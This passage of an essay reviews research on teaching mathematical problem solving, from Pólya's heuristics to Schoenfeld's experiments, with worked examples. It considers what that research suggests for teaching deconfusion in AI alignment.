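# Teaching mathematical problem solving from Pólya to Schoenfeld, and what it predicts for teaching deconfusion in AI alignment

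## Pólya's strategies and the problem of teaching deconfusion

Researchers in mathematical problem solving study how people work on mathematical questions for which they have no ready method, and whether teaching can make them better at it. The subject took its modern form from the mathematician George Pólya's short book *How to Solve It* (1945), which collects the questions a good solver asks and names the strategies behind them. Teachers have tried to apply its advice ever since, with mixed results, and education researchers have spent several decades finding out why.

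Deconfusion is a much newer term from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It means, roughly, turning a muddled question into one that somebody can make progress on. Some people who do this work want to teach it. They face a version of the difficulty that Pólya's readers faced, which is how to teach a way of approaching questions the learner has never seen.

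### Problems, exercises and heuristics

The word "problem" has two meanings in mathematics teaching, and writers on the subject have often switched between them. In *Learning to Think Mathematically*, a long review of the field, Alan Schoenfeld (1992) takes both from Webster's dictionary. A problem is either anything that one is required to do or a question that is perplexing or difficult. School textbooks mostly contain the first kind. Schoenfeld's example is a page of mental arithmetic from 1897, which includes a worked solution for the cost of plowing 32 acres at $3.75 an acre. Since $3.75 is three-eighths of $10, the cost is three-eighths of $320, or $120. The same trick solves all the exercises that follow, which include finding the cost of 72 sheep at $6.25 a head and 88 barrels of flour at $3.75 a barrel.

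Tasks like these are exercises. A problem, in the sense used here, is a task for which the person attempting it knows no ready method. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, points out that this does not depend on how difficult the task is. Solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns by hand would take him a great deal of time and agony, but he knows how to do it, so it is not a problem for him. The same task can therefore be a problem for a pupil and an exercise for the pupil's teacher. Pólya makes nearly the same distinction. His "routine problem" is one a student solves by putting new numbers into a known general solution, or by following a worked example step by step. He thought that a class might need many of these, but that setting nothing else was inexcusable.

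A heuristic, or strategy, is a rule of thumb, such as "try special cases," that often helps with a problem but doesn't guarantee a solution. Pólya also used the word in an older sense, for the study of how people discover and invent. He traced this study back through Leibniz and Descartes to the Greek geometer Pappus, and thought his own contemporaries had almost forgotten it. He considered rules that always work as unattainable as the philosophers' stone, but his questions could keep a discouraged solver thinking by suggesting one more thing to try. For *Looking back on Pólya's teaching of problem solving*, the Australian mathematics educator Kaye Stacey (2022) reread his books on the subject and found that all of them warned against expecting infallible rules.

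### Pólya's four phases

Pólya wrote *How to Solve It* in German while he was teaching in Zürich. Four publishers turned down the English version before Princeton University Press took it, and it went on to sell more than a million copies. It opens with a list of questions and suggestions, which Pólya groups under four phases of work:

1. Understand the problem. The solver says what the unknown is, what the data are and what condition links them, draws a figure and chooses notation.
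2. Devise a plan. The solver looks for a connection between the data and the unknown, usually by recalling a related problem. If none comes to mind, the solver invents an easier one, a more general one or a more special one.
3. Carry out the plan, checking each step.
4. Look back. The solver tests the result, looks for another way to derive it, and asks what else the result or the method could be good for.

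The phases are less orderly in practice than they look in writing. Pólya expected a solver to start with an incomplete view of the problem and to change it several times before finishing. He also thought that most of the achievement lay in the second phase, devising a plan, since carrying out the plan takes mainly patience.

Most of the book is a dictionary of 67 short articles on the strategies and related matters, some historical and a few of them jokes. The article on generalization gives a good example of what a strategy can do. A line and a regular octahedron (the solid with eight triangular faces) have fixed positions in space, and the task is to find a plane through the line that cuts the octahedron into two equal volumes. Pólya replaces the octahedron with any solid that has a center of symmetry. It is then clear that the plane has to pass through the line and the center. The general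 problem is easier than the special one because whoever thinks of it has already picked out the one property of the octahedron that matters. Pólya comments that inventing the second problem was the main achievement in solving the first.

### The diagonal of a box

Pólya illustrates all four phases with the problem of finding the diagonal of a rectangular box, given its length, width and height. He imagines a class that knows Pythagoras's theorem but hardly any solid geometry, and suggests that the teacher use the classroom as the box.

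The class begins by naming the unknown, the length *x* of the diagonal, and the data, the three edges *a*, *b* and *c*. The teacher asks whether the data are enough to determine *x*. They are, because the three edges determine the box and therefore its diagonal.

Then the teacher asks whether anyone knows a related problem, and in Pólya's script nobody replies. One way forward is to look for a simpler problem of the same sort in the plane. The flat counterpart of a box is a rectangle, and the class can find the diagonal of a rectangle, since it is the hypotenuse of a right triangle. The floor of the room is such a rectangle, with sides *a* and *b*. Call its diagonal *y*. The diagonal of the box is also the diagonal of a rectangle, the upright one that slices the room from corner to opposite corner, and the sides of that rectangle are *y* and the height *c*. So the class applies Pythagoras's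 theorem twice:

*y*² = *a*² + *b*²

*x*² = *y*² + *c*²

and therefore *x* = √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²).

Most students would stop here, but Pólya has them test the formula. It contains all three edges, and swapping any two of them changes nothing, which is right because length, width and height play the same part in the problem. If the height shrinks to zero, the formula becomes the one for the diagonal of a rectangle. If every edge grows twelvefold, so does the diagonal. Pólya then looks for another problem the formula can solve. A flagpole 8 yards high stands in the middle of a flat roof measuring 21 yards by 16, and four cables run from a point 2 yards below its top to the corners of the roof. Each cable is the diagonal of a box with edges of 10.5, 8 and 6 yards, so it is 14.5 yards long.

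The example also shows that Pólya meant teachers to start with the most general question on the list and get more specific only as far as the class needs. He thought "Could you apply the theorem of Pythagoras?" was about the worst question a teacher could start with. A student who is far from the solution won't see the point of it, and a student who is close will have nothing left to do. Neither learns anything to use on the next problem or sees how the teacher thought of the question. But a general question can give too little help. In Pólya's own script, the teacher has to give a series of increasingly explicit hints before the class finds the triangle.

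Pólya thought people learn to solve problems as they learn to swim, by imitation and practice. If the same question keeps helping a student, he argued, the student will notice and begin to ask it unprompted. He ran no trials and relied on his own experience of solving problems and teaching mathematics.

### What deconfusion means

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, describes deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." People who are confused in this way seldom know it. Nate Soares then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. He uses infinity as his example. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and whether one could subtract infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. He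 writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By twenty he could think about the matter clearly, without having Georg Cantor's ability, because he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others had since worked out. In Cantor's arithmetic, an infinite number minus itself has no definite value, so one can't subtract infinity from both sides.

In 2021 another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, proposed a narrower account. In his account, deconfusing an idea means dissolving the confusion by reducing the idea to better-understood ones, with some application in mind. The application can be anything, even curiosity, but it guides the work. The researcher looks for a version of the idea that serves the application and doesn't need to find its true essence. Shimi also excludes confusion that a newcomer could resolve by studying an existing textbook. This makes deconfusion more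 demanding than problem solving in one respect. A task counts as a problem if the person attempting it lacks a method, even when the teacher has one, but with deconfusion in Shimi's sense, usually nobody has one yet.

An example from alignment theory illustrates such a confusion. A Go program considers only a board and stones, which is one reason nobody fears that it will take over the world, however fast its computer. Some of the dangers that alignment researchers worry about seem to arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world," and Soares asks what that phrase means. It can't mean that reality itself is literally among the possibilities the system considers, because ancient humans reasoned perfectly well about the world without any notion that physical equations describe it. It might mean that the system builds little models of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear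 why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares does not answer. He suspects that all of these questions are confused, and he offers them only to point towards a part of the alignment problem that he cannot yet name precisely, which he considers half the work of solving a problem.

Successful work of this kind may look modest. One of MIRI's examples is logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Soares values it less for any particular theorem than because nobody could write down such a theory a few years earlier. He admits that such results tend to sound obvious once stated, and that the case for their importance rests mostly on abstract argument, with little practical demonstration.

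### Why compare the two

People can learn finished concepts from others fairly easily, as the young Soares did from Cantor, but the ability to produce such concepts may be harder to teach. Soares wrote that until recently, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to find mathematicians of a rather unusual kind. If that ability could be taught, MIRI and similar institutes would depend less on finding people who already had it.

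Mathematics teachers have been trying to teach a skill of this general type since 1945, and unlike alignment researchers they have decades of results. Schoenfeld began his research and courses in 1975, when mathematicians recognized themselves in Pólya's descriptions but nobody had managed to teach students to use the strategies effectively. In 1980 the main American association of mathematics teachers made problem solving its first recommendation for schools. The results need careful reading, because "problem solving" covered many kinds of teaching. Schoenfeld reports that in a 1983 survey of American college mathematics departments, some courses under that name trained students for competitions, others taught standard modeling techniques, and others were remedial classes in basic skills. He judged that much of what went by the name in the 1980s was superficial. Only studies that set real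 problems, in the sense defined above, bear on deconfusion.

The main difference between the two cases is that Pólya's student is given a clearly stated problem, whereas the alignment researcher has to find out what the question is. In the box problem, for example, the unknown, the data and the condition are already clear. Pólya recognized that in practical problems, such as building a dam, people often start from hazy ideas, and that clarifying the concepts can be an important part of the work. He notes that doctors before Pasteur had only a hazy notion of infection, which made it harder for them to check infectious disease. He believed that the procedures of solution were essentially the same for both kinds of problem. That may be so, but every example in the classroom part of his book starts from a finished statement, as did the tasks in Schoenfeld's early experiments. In listing the limits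 of that work, Schoenfeld notes that one or two people worked in a laboratory, for a fairly short time, with a problem and a goal that he had chosen.

Those experiments did yield a way to break the skill into parts. In his 1985 book *Mathematical Problem Solving*, Schoenfeld argued that four things are necessary and sufficient to explain why an attempt at a problem succeeded or failed. He had ample evidence for this in mathematics and conjectured that it also held elsewhere, which he supported with cases such as writing an essay. When he later extended the theory to activities like teaching and medical practice, he added the person's goals, since nobody fixes them in advance outside the laboratory.

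The first of the four categories, knowledge, consists of the facts, procedures and familiar patterns that the solver can use, such as Pythagoras's theorem in the box problem. Strategies are the heuristics Pólya described. Monitoring means checking during the work whether an approach is working, and changing it if it isn't. Schoenfeld writes that unsuccessful solvers tend to pick an approach quickly and stick with it regardless. Beliefs are what solvers take for granted about themselves, mathematics and problems. Students who have only worked short exercises, for example, come to think that any problem takes five minutes at most, and they give up on ones they might have solved.

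## Why naming a strategy does not teach it

Strategies are the one part of Schoenfeld's four-part account that Pólya named, and researchers tried early on to teach them directly. As a young mathematician, Schoenfeld recognized his own thinking in *How to Solve It* and wondered why nobody had taught him the strategies. In MathBlog's *An Interview with Alan Schoenfeld*, he recalls asking mathematics education researchers and coaches for the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest. They told him the ideas might feel right but didn't work. Most research from before 1980 supports their view.

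### What the early studies found

Some researchers taught students strategies and tested whether this helped. Others recorded students at work and checked whether those who used more strategies solved more problems.

Wilson (1967) and Smith (1973) taught strategies that were supposed to be general, and tested whether students could transfer them to problems unlike those they had learned on. Schoenfeld reports in his 1992 review that the strategies did not carry over to new domains. In *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (1979), he had written only that Smith's study gave some evidence of less transfer than one would hope for, and had treated Wilson's results as more optimistic. He concluded there that in short, small experiments, a good share of the test problems should resemble the ones used in teaching. That makes an effect easier to detect, but it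 also makes a good result weaker evidence that students can handle problems that look new to them.

Two other teaching studies were somewhat more encouraging. In 1972 Lucas found that calculus students who were taught heuristics spent less time studying and checked their work more. Schoenfeld thought Lucas's results were hard to interpret because so many things vary at once in a real classroom. In 1975 Goldberg found some evidence that explicit instruction in heuristics helped students in a number theory course, who weren't mathematics majors, construct proofs.

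Kilpatrick in 1967, Lucas in 1974 and Kantowski in 1977 observed students and reported that those who used more heuristic strategies tended to score higher, both on ability tests and on specially constructed problem sets, though the relationship was fairly small. Kantowski followed only eight ninth graders through nonroutine geometry problems, enough to see in detail how they worked but too few to measure a correlation precisely.

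In *Processes, Conceptual Knowledge, and Mathematical Problem-Solving Ability*, Webb (1979) studied a larger group, interviewing 40 high school students one at a time while they solved eight problems. He taped the interviews and later coded them, counting how often each student used each process. He also measured the students' mathematics achievement and their verbal, spatial and reasoning abilities. These measures are important because able students may use more strategies and also solve more problems, without the strategies being the reason. But counting can mislead in a way that no ability test can correct, because a student who tries five special cases that lead nowhere gets a higher count than one who picks the right case immediately.

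In 1979 Edward Begle, who had directed one of the main American "new math" projects of the 1960s, reviewed the evidence and found that it gave no clear direction for teaching. He saw enough signs that strategies are "both problem- and student-specific" to call it far too simplistic to look for one or a few to teach to all or most students. A year later Harvey and Romberg compiled the dissertations of the 1970s and judged that teaching strategies was promising but had not yet produced much.

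Begle's observation has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps there are no useful general strategies, and skill at problem solving is just a large collection of tricks for particular kinds of problem. Or perhaps the strategies are real but were described too coarsely for anyone to learn them. Schoenfeld argued for the second explanation.

### Why AI researchers did not build on Pólya

People who wrote problem-solving programs ran into a similar difficulty. Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Herbert Simon, learned about heuristic from Pólya himself, in the classroom, as a physics student at Stanford (National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1997). In 1983 Newell wrote a chapter about Pólya's relation to AI and summed up its theme as "Polya revered and Polya ignored."

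AI researchers revered Pólya for making heuristic a serious subject again, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that everyone should know his work. But in a chapter that Schoenfeld quotes at length, Newell found that nobody in AI had seriously built on it, because they considered it too informal. Newell cites Hunt, who complained in 1975 that Pólya had devoted a whole volume to analogy and induction yet offered "ad hoc examples but no general rules."

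To make a computer of that period try an easier related problem, a programmer had to specify which features of the problem to change, how to tell whether the new problem was easier, and how to use its solution on the original one. Pólya illustrates these steps with examples but doesn't give a procedure for them. An experienced mathematician can fill in the missing steps, often without noticing that they are missing. A student who has never used the strategy has to work them out, much as the programmer did.

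### Recognizing a strategy and carrying it out

Schoenfeld faults Pólya's accounts for being descriptive rather than prescriptive. They contain enough detail for a reader to recognize a strategy in use, but not enough for someone who doesn't already know the strategy to carry it out. This would explain why mathematicians admired the book and students got little from it. The mathematicians had picked up many specific techniques over years of practice, mostly without naming them, and Pólya's labels fitted things they could already do. Schoenfeld (2022), in *Thoughts on Pólya's legacy*, says the ideas also weren't quite specific enough to help teachers bring the strategies to life in a classroom.

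A problem from *How to Solve It* shows what is missing. The task is to construct, with straightedge and compass, a square whose four corners lie on the sides of a given triangle. Pólya uses it to illustrate the advice to solve a related problem first. Schoenfeld has long set the same problem in his course. When he asks for an easier related problem, his students usually begin by suggesting that the triangle be equilateral, right-angled, or isosceles. Some suggest inscribing a circle instead of a square. These are all reasonable answers, but his classes have never got from any of them to a solution of the original problem.

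Pólya keeps the triangle and the square but requires only three of the square's corners to lie on the triangle. Such a square is easy to draw, with its base on the triangle's base and its upper left corner on the left side. If the square grows while those three corners stay on the triangle, its fourth corner moves along a straight line through the triangle's lower left vertex. This line meets the right side at the fourth corner of the square the problem asks for. Occasionally one of Schoenfeld's students suggests starting with a square and building a triangle around it, which also works. But students can follow Pólya's advice correctly and still get nowhere, because it covers many different moves and only some of them help.

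Shimi's definition of deconfusion is descriptive in the same way, as definitions usually are. A reader can use it to recognize Cantor's work as an example, but it gives little help to someone with a new confusion, who has to find out which better-understood ideas to use.

### Three problems for one strategy

Schoenfeld's most detailed example is the strategy of examining special cases. The general advice is that considering various special cases of an unfamiliar problem may suggest a solution, or at least show whether one is plausible. He gives three problems where this helps but leaves out the full solutions. They are short, and working through them shows how different the useful cases are.

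One problem asks for a formula for the sum

1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + *n*/(*n* + 1)!

where 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The helpful special cases are the small values of *n*, taken in order. For *n* = 1 the sum is 1/2. For *n* = 2 it is 5/6, for *n* = 3 it is 23/24, and for *n* = 4 it is 119/120. Each of these is just short of 1, and the denominators are 2!, 3!, 4! and 5!. This suggests that the sum is always

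1 − 1/(*n* + 1)!

The guess still needs a proof, and induction provides one. The formula is right for *n* = 1. Suppose it is right for some value *n*. The next term to add is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)!, and 1/(*n* + 1)! is the same as (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 2)!. The new sum is therefore

1 − (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 2)! + (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)! = 1 − 1/(*n* + 2)!

which is the formula for the next value of *n*. It therefore holds for every *n*.

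Another problem concerns two polynomials with the same coefficients in opposite orders:

*P*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ

*Q*(*x*) = *a*ₙ + *a*ₙ₋₁*x* + … + *a*₀*x*ⁿ

The question is how the roots of *P*, the values of *x* that make it zero, are related to the roots of *Q*. There is an *n* here too, so a student who has just found the factorial sum may well try *n* = 1, 2, 3 again. The case *n* = 1 is encouraging, since the roots are −*a*₀/*a*₁ and −*a*₁/*a*₀. But for *n* = 2 the quadratic formula gives expressions with square roots, and their connection is hard to see. For *n* = 3 the general formula is much worse. Schoenfeld warns that this approach can turn into a wild goose chase.

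It is better to look at polynomials that are easy to factor. Schoenfeld's example is

*P*(*x*) = (2*x* + 1)(*x* + 4)(3*x* − 2) = 6*x*³ + 23*x*² − 6*x* − 8

Reversing the coefficients gives

*Q*(*x*) = −8*x*³ − 6*x*² + 23*x* + 6 = (*x* + 2)(4*x* + 1)(3 − 2*x*)

Each factor of *Q* is a factor of *P* with its two coefficients swapped. The roots of *P* are −1/2, −4 and 2/3, and the roots of *Q* are their reciprocals, −2, −1/4 and 3/2.

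The general proof starts from the identity *Q*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ*P*(1/*x*), which holds for any nonzero *x* because multiplying by *x*ⁿ turns *a*₀ into *a*₀*x*ⁿ, *a*₁/*x* into *a*₁*x*ⁿ⁻¹, and so on down to *a*ₙ. If *r* is a nonzero root of *P*, then *Q*(1/*r*) = *P*(*r*)/*r*ⁿ = 0, so 1/*r* is a root of *Q*. The only exception is a root of zero, which has no reciprocal. The special cases helped identify what to prove, but they did not supply the proof, which doesn't use factors.

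The remaining problem starts with any two real numbers, *a*₀ and *a*₁, and makes each later number the average of the two before it:

*a*ₙ = (*a*ₙ₋₂ + *a*ₙ₋₁)/2

The question is whether the sequence settles down to a limit and, if so, what the limit is. Working out the terms in order gives (*a*₀ + *a*₁)/2, then (*a*₀ + 3*a*₁)/4, then (3*a*₀ + 5*a*₁)/8, and the limit is not obvious from these. It is much easier to see if the starting values are 0 and 1. The sequence is then

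0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16, …

On a number line, this is a step of 1 to the right, then 1/2 to the left, 1/4 to the right, 1/8 to the left and so on. Each step is half as long as the one before and in the opposite direction. The limit is therefore the sum of a geometric series:

1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3

So the sequence ends up two-thirds of the way from the first number to the second. The same must be true for any starting values, because moving or stretching the number line doesn't affect which point is halfway between two others. The general limit is

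*a*₀ + (2/3)(*a*₁ − *a*₀) = (*a*₀ + 2*a*₁)/3

All three solutions examine special cases, but a student would have to learn three different things to find them:

- If a whole number *n* plays a prominent part in the problem, try *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and look for a pattern.
- If the problem is about the roots of polynomials, try polynomials that factor easily.
- If each term of a sequence depends on earlier terms, try starting values of 0 and 1, provided the result will still apply to other starting values.

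Schoenfeld thinks one could find a dozen more strategies under this label, and that almost all of Pólya's other strategies are similar. In studies from 1979 and 1981, Edward Silver found that using related problems is also much more complex than it first appears.

This suggests another explanation for the disappointing results on transfer. Suppose a teacher introduces special cases with problems like the factorial sum and then tests the class on the reversed polynomials. Many students will try *n* = 1, 2, 3 and get stuck. The experimenter will record that the strategy failed to transfer, although the students never learned the strategy the new problem needed. Schoenfeld doesn't show that this happened in Wilson's or Smith's experiments, so it is only a possible explanation of their results.

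### Splitting a strategy family

If each of Pólya's labels covers several related strategies, a teacher can teach them separately. The first step is to collect problems that fit a label and examine how they were solved. Schoenfeld found at least a dozen ways to make an easier related problem. One is to reduce the number of dimensions, as Pólya's class did when it replaced the box with a rectangle. Another is to relax a condition, as in the problem of the square in the triangle. A third is to solve a version with fewer variables.

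The next step is to teach each member of the family on its own. Schoenfeld gave his students sets of problems that looked different but could be solved with the same specific strategy. On the first problem he might have to tell them the strategy, but more often he picked out a useful step a student had taken and explained why it was important. On the second he might ask whether they had seen a method that could help. Once they had a solution, he discussed what the two problems had in common. Some resemblances are hard to see. For example, the problem of finding the sum of the first 97 odd numbers doesn't mention *n*, but 97 can be treated as a value of *n*. The sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which suggests that the answer is 97², or 9,409.

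The last step is to recombine the strategies in a family. Over several weeks, Schoenfeld set fewer and fewer problems for any one strategy, until they appeared only occasionally among other kinds of problems. The students then had to recognize for themselves when the strategy would help. Once they knew enough strategies in a family, they could also use Pólya's label to recall several things they knew how to do.

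There is reasonable evidence that students can learn strategies taught this way. Schoenfeld reports that after his course, students could solve more unfamiliar problems, and harder ones, than before. They improved on problems like those from class, on problems that looked different but needed similar methods, and on problems he had taken from collections with no obvious connection to Pólya's methods. The last result is the most impressive because practice on familiar types doesn't easily explain it. In a small training experiment he published in 1979, students who learned five explicit strategies also improved more than students who only practiced on the same problems.

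Schoenfeld calls the course an existence proof that such teaching can succeed. It can't show how much of the improvement came from splitting the strategies, because he also taught students to monitor their work and tried to change their beliefs about mathematics. He taught the course himself, and many of his students had been admitted to Berkeley, a highly selective university, so another teacher with other students might get smaller gains.

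Splitting the families also gives students much more to learn. If 20 of Pólya's labels each covered a dozen strategies, a student would have to learn 240 strategies and when each one applies. The more specific a strategy is, the fewer problems it fits, and one that tells the student exactly what to do turns the problem into an exercise. Begle was therefore partly right, since the strategies that students can learn are tied to fairly particular kinds of problem. By 2010, Schoenfeld no longer gave strategies their own category. He explains that he had always considered them a form of knowledge, and had kept them separate in his earlier work to show that they mattered.

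Schoenfeld thought in 1985 that the theoretical difficulty was over and that the remaining work was practical: splitting each of Pólya's main strategies into its parts and finding out how much teaching each part needed. He believed that any student should then be able to learn to solve problems. "I hoped that some such work would take place," Schoenfeld wrote in 2013, but it had not. He thinks the main reason is that promotion at research universities depends more on theory and individual achievement, while this work is practical and needs a team. Changing fashions in educational research may also have played a part. The method has support from his own course and experiments, but nobody has carried out the full program that would show how far it extends.

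### How textbooks turned strategies into drill

American schools adopted Pólya's vocabulary. The 1980 yearbook of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics reproduced his four-phase plan at the front, and its articles refer to him throughout. Schoenfeld found that textbooks of the period usually kept problem solving apart from ordinary lessons. Some scattered a few special problems through the book as a reward or a break, which implied that they weren't part of real mathematics. Many textbooks also had sections on particular strategies. A section on finding patterns might show students how to try *n* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and guess the general result. Students then practiced this in class and for homework, and took a test on it.

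Students in a section on finding patterns know what to do before they have read the question. Schoenfeld objects that a strategy taught this way becomes an algorithm and is no longer a heuristic in Pólya's sense. The strategy itself may be good, and trying *n* = 1, 2, 3 is one of the specific strategies he taught in his own course. His students also practiced it in batches, but they later met problems where it applied and no heading indicated that it did.

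Most mathematics lessons left little room for that kind of practice. A 1988 report on American schools by Dossey, Mullis and colleagues found that teachers mainly explained the material, worked problems at the board and then had students practice on their own, and that this had not changed between 1978 and 1986. Hugh Burkhardt, a British specialist in mathematics education, pointed out the same year that real problem solving is much harder to teach. The teacher has to see where an unexpected approach might lead and decide when to help each student and how much to give away. Teachers also often don't have an answer in front of the class, which many find uncomfortable. In textbook drill, the teacher and students both know the method in advance, so students never have to decide which of the strategies they know is worth trying.

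## Knowing when to use a strategy

A student who has learned a specific strategy still has to think of it when it would help. In textbook drills, students can infer which strategy to use from the section heading. Schoenfeld studied what students do without such headings in a small training experiment, published in 1979, that recorded both how they worked and what they solved.

### The 1979 experiment

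Schoenfeld wanted to know whether students pick up strategies by working on problems and studying good solutions, or whether they need someone to name the strategies. He recruited seven volunteers from advanced mathematics courses at Berkeley, all mathematics or science majors, and picked four at random to learn five strategies by name. The other three got the same problems, solutions and working time, but nobody mentioned the strategies.

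Each student worked alone and thought aloud. They began with a test of five problems, with up to 20 minutes for each, and finished with a test of five new ones. In between, they had five practice sessions over two weeks, with four problems in each session. They worked on each practice problem for up to 15 minutes, then read a solution and heard a similar one on tape. The 20 practice problems included the five from the first test. Schoenfeld had chosen the problems so that each strategy suited four practice problems and one problem on the final test.

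These were the strategies:

- Draw a diagram if possible.
- If the problem contains a whole-number parameter such as *n*, work out the first few cases and look for a pattern, or see what changes between *n* and *n* + 1.
- Argue by contradiction, which means assuming that the statement is false and deriving something impossible. Alternatively, prove "if X, then Y" by showing that if Y is false, X must be false too.
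- Solve a similar problem with fewer variables.
- Set subgoals, so that part of the answer leads to the rest.

The trained students heard a ten-minute tape about the strategies and had the list in front of them during practice and the final test. Notes beside each solution showed where it used a strategy. On the tape for one problem, the untrained students heard a suggestion to calculate a few sums and see what happened. The trained students first heard the *n* in the problem pointed out as the reason for calculating. They also practiced one strategy per session, while the untrained students saw the problems in mixed order. Colleagues of Schoenfeld listened to all the tapes and heard no difference in clarity or enthusiasm.

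Every five minutes during the final test, the students got a reminder to stop, take a deep breath, look over their work and decide whether to go on in the same direction. The trained students were also reminded to look over the list.

### What the students solved

The table gives the number of problems, out of five, that each student solved completely.

| Student | Group | First test | Final test | Change |
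|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untrained | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Untrained | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | Untrained | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Trained | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 5 | Trained | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 6 | Trained | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 7 | Trained | 0 | 2 | +2 |

Every trained student improved by at least two problems, and no untrained student improved by more than one. Suppose the training had no effect, so that each student would have changed by the same amount in either group. Then the result depends only on which four students the random draw happened to pick for training. The number of ways to pick four students out of seven is

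7!/(4! × 3!) = 35

and only one of them picks the four who improved most. The probability of this result by luck is therefore 1/35, or about 0.029, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Schoenfeld describes it as the probability that all four trained students would outscore the other three. That is true of the improvements but not of the final scores, since two trained and two untrained students finished with two problems each.

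With groups this small, no result could have given a lower probability. A stricter test would also count the opposite extreme, in which the trained students improved least, doubling the probability to 2/35, or about 0.057. But the pattern also holds under more lenient marking. Schoenfeld separately counted problems that a student would clearly have finished with another five or ten minutes. If these count as solved, the trained students improved by two or three problems and the others still by at most one.

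### How they worked

One problem on the final test asks for a proof that, for any positive numbers *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*,

(*p*² + 1)(*q*² + 1)(*r*² + 1)(*s*² + 1)/(*pqrs*) ≥ 16

Multiplying out the top gives 16 terms and no obvious way forward. But the left side is really the same expression four times over, (*x*² + 1)/*x*, with *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* in turn in place of *x*. So it makes sense to look at the version with one variable. A square is never negative, which means that

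(*x* − 1)² = *x*² − 2*x* + 1 ≥ 0

and so *x*² + 1 ≥ 2*x*. Dividing by *x*, which is positive, gives

(*x*² + 1)/*x* ≥ 2

Each of the four factors is at least 2, so their product is at least 2⁴, or 16.

Three of the four trained students solved the problem. Student 4 said at once that the fewer-variables strategy applied, spent about eight minutes on a version with two variables, and then solved the version with one in another four minutes. Student 5 went down the list of strategies, rejected diagrams, whole-number parameters and the contrapositive, and had a solution by the first reminder. Student 6 went straight to the algebra and didn't look at the list in front of her until the reminder came. She then chose the right strategy and solved the problem after a few minutes' work on two variables. Student 7 spent about eight minutes trying to show that the inequality was false and ran out of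 time.

Students 2 and 3, who had no training, were still trying to factor the expanded expression after the third reminder. Student 1 saw within seconds that she needed to show that (*p*² + 1)/*p* is at least 2. She then tried induction, which can't work because *p* can be any positive number and induction only covers whole ones. Finally, she sketched an accurate graph and remarked that she could find the minimum by calculus. She had worked out the strategy herself after noticing that the practice solutions to problems with many variables started with one or two. Schoenfeld first writes that none of the untrained students solved this problem and that Student 1 "got an 'almost,'" but two pages later he writes that one of them did. The first version is probably right, since it explains her mark.

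In another problem, students had to find how many subsets a set of *n* elements has, counting the empty set. A set with one element has two subsets, a set with two has four, and a set with three has eight. The number doubles with each new element because every existing subset can either include it or leave it out, so the answer is 2ⁿ. All four trained students solved this. None of the untrained students solved it or even tried small values of *n*, although they had seen four solutions that began that way. They still remembered the practice problems, since afterwards they could recite some of them almost word for word.

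The inequality and the subsets problem account for the trained group's whole advantage on the final test. The trained students got 13 correct solutions in total, seven on these two problems and six out of a possible 12 on the other three. The untrained students got five in total. If Student 1 did not solve the inequality, all five were on the other three problems, out of a possible nine. The trained group had done worse on the first test, so similar results on these three problems could hide some improvement, but the scores alone are no evidence that the other three strategies helped.

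Schoenfeld did think that diagrams helped. The relevant problem asks for which values of *a* the equations

*x*² − *y*² = 0

(*x* − *a*)² + *y*² = 1

have no solution, one, two, three or four. On a graph, the first equation is a pair of diagonal lines that cross at the origin, and the second is a circle of radius 1 with its center on the horizontal axis, at *a*. If the circle is far from the origin, it misses both lines. As it slides inwards it touches both of them when *a* is √2 or −√2, which gives two solutions. Closer in, it cuts each line twice and gives four, except when *a* is 1 or −1. There it passes through the point where the lines cross, so two of the four solutions coincide and three remain. It never gives exactly one. One student was deep in an incorrect algebraic solution when the reminder came, said "Oh, sure: draw a diagram," and then solved the problem easily.

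The results for contradiction and subgoals were inconclusive. The problem meant for contradiction was to prove that two whole numbers have only one greatest common divisor, and some students couldn't see that there was anything to prove. The problem meant for subgoals was to show that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by six, which can be done by showing separately that it is divisible by two and by three. Schoenfeld later judged his teaching of subgoals inadequate. He wrote that "subgoals" is a label for a whole class of skills, and that it was naive to expect students to learn them from so few problems.

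The comparison has weaknesses besides the number of students. Practicing one strategy at a time may have helped the trained group see what the solutions had in common, even without the names, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this grouping from the effect of the names. The list also made choosing a strategy on the final test much easier than it usually is. The trained students had five options in plain view, knew these were meant to help, and heard a reminder every five minutes to consider them. Schoenfeld thought that without the reminders they would have left several problems unsolved. He concluded that teachers have to show students when to use a strategy as well as how, and that researchers knew little about how people decide when to use one.

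### What makes a good cue

A cue is a feature of a problem that suggests which strategy to try. The clearest example is a whole-number parameter, since a student can see an *n* on the page before understanding much else about the problem and can test the strategy with a few minutes of arithmetic. In 1979, Schoenfeld wondered whether there were other cues like it that teachers could include in their lessons.

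Even this cue can mislead. One problem on the first test was to prove that if 2ⁿ − 1 is a prime number, then *n* is prime too. It has an *n* in plain view, and the small cases agree with the statement, but they don't suggest a proof. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, reports that many students had no idea where to begin, or did a few calculations of this kind and got stuck. A typical mathematician said immediately that the proof had to be by contradiction. The assumption that 2ⁿ − 1 is prime gives the solver almost nothing to calculate with. But if *n* is not prime, it has two factors, *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, and then

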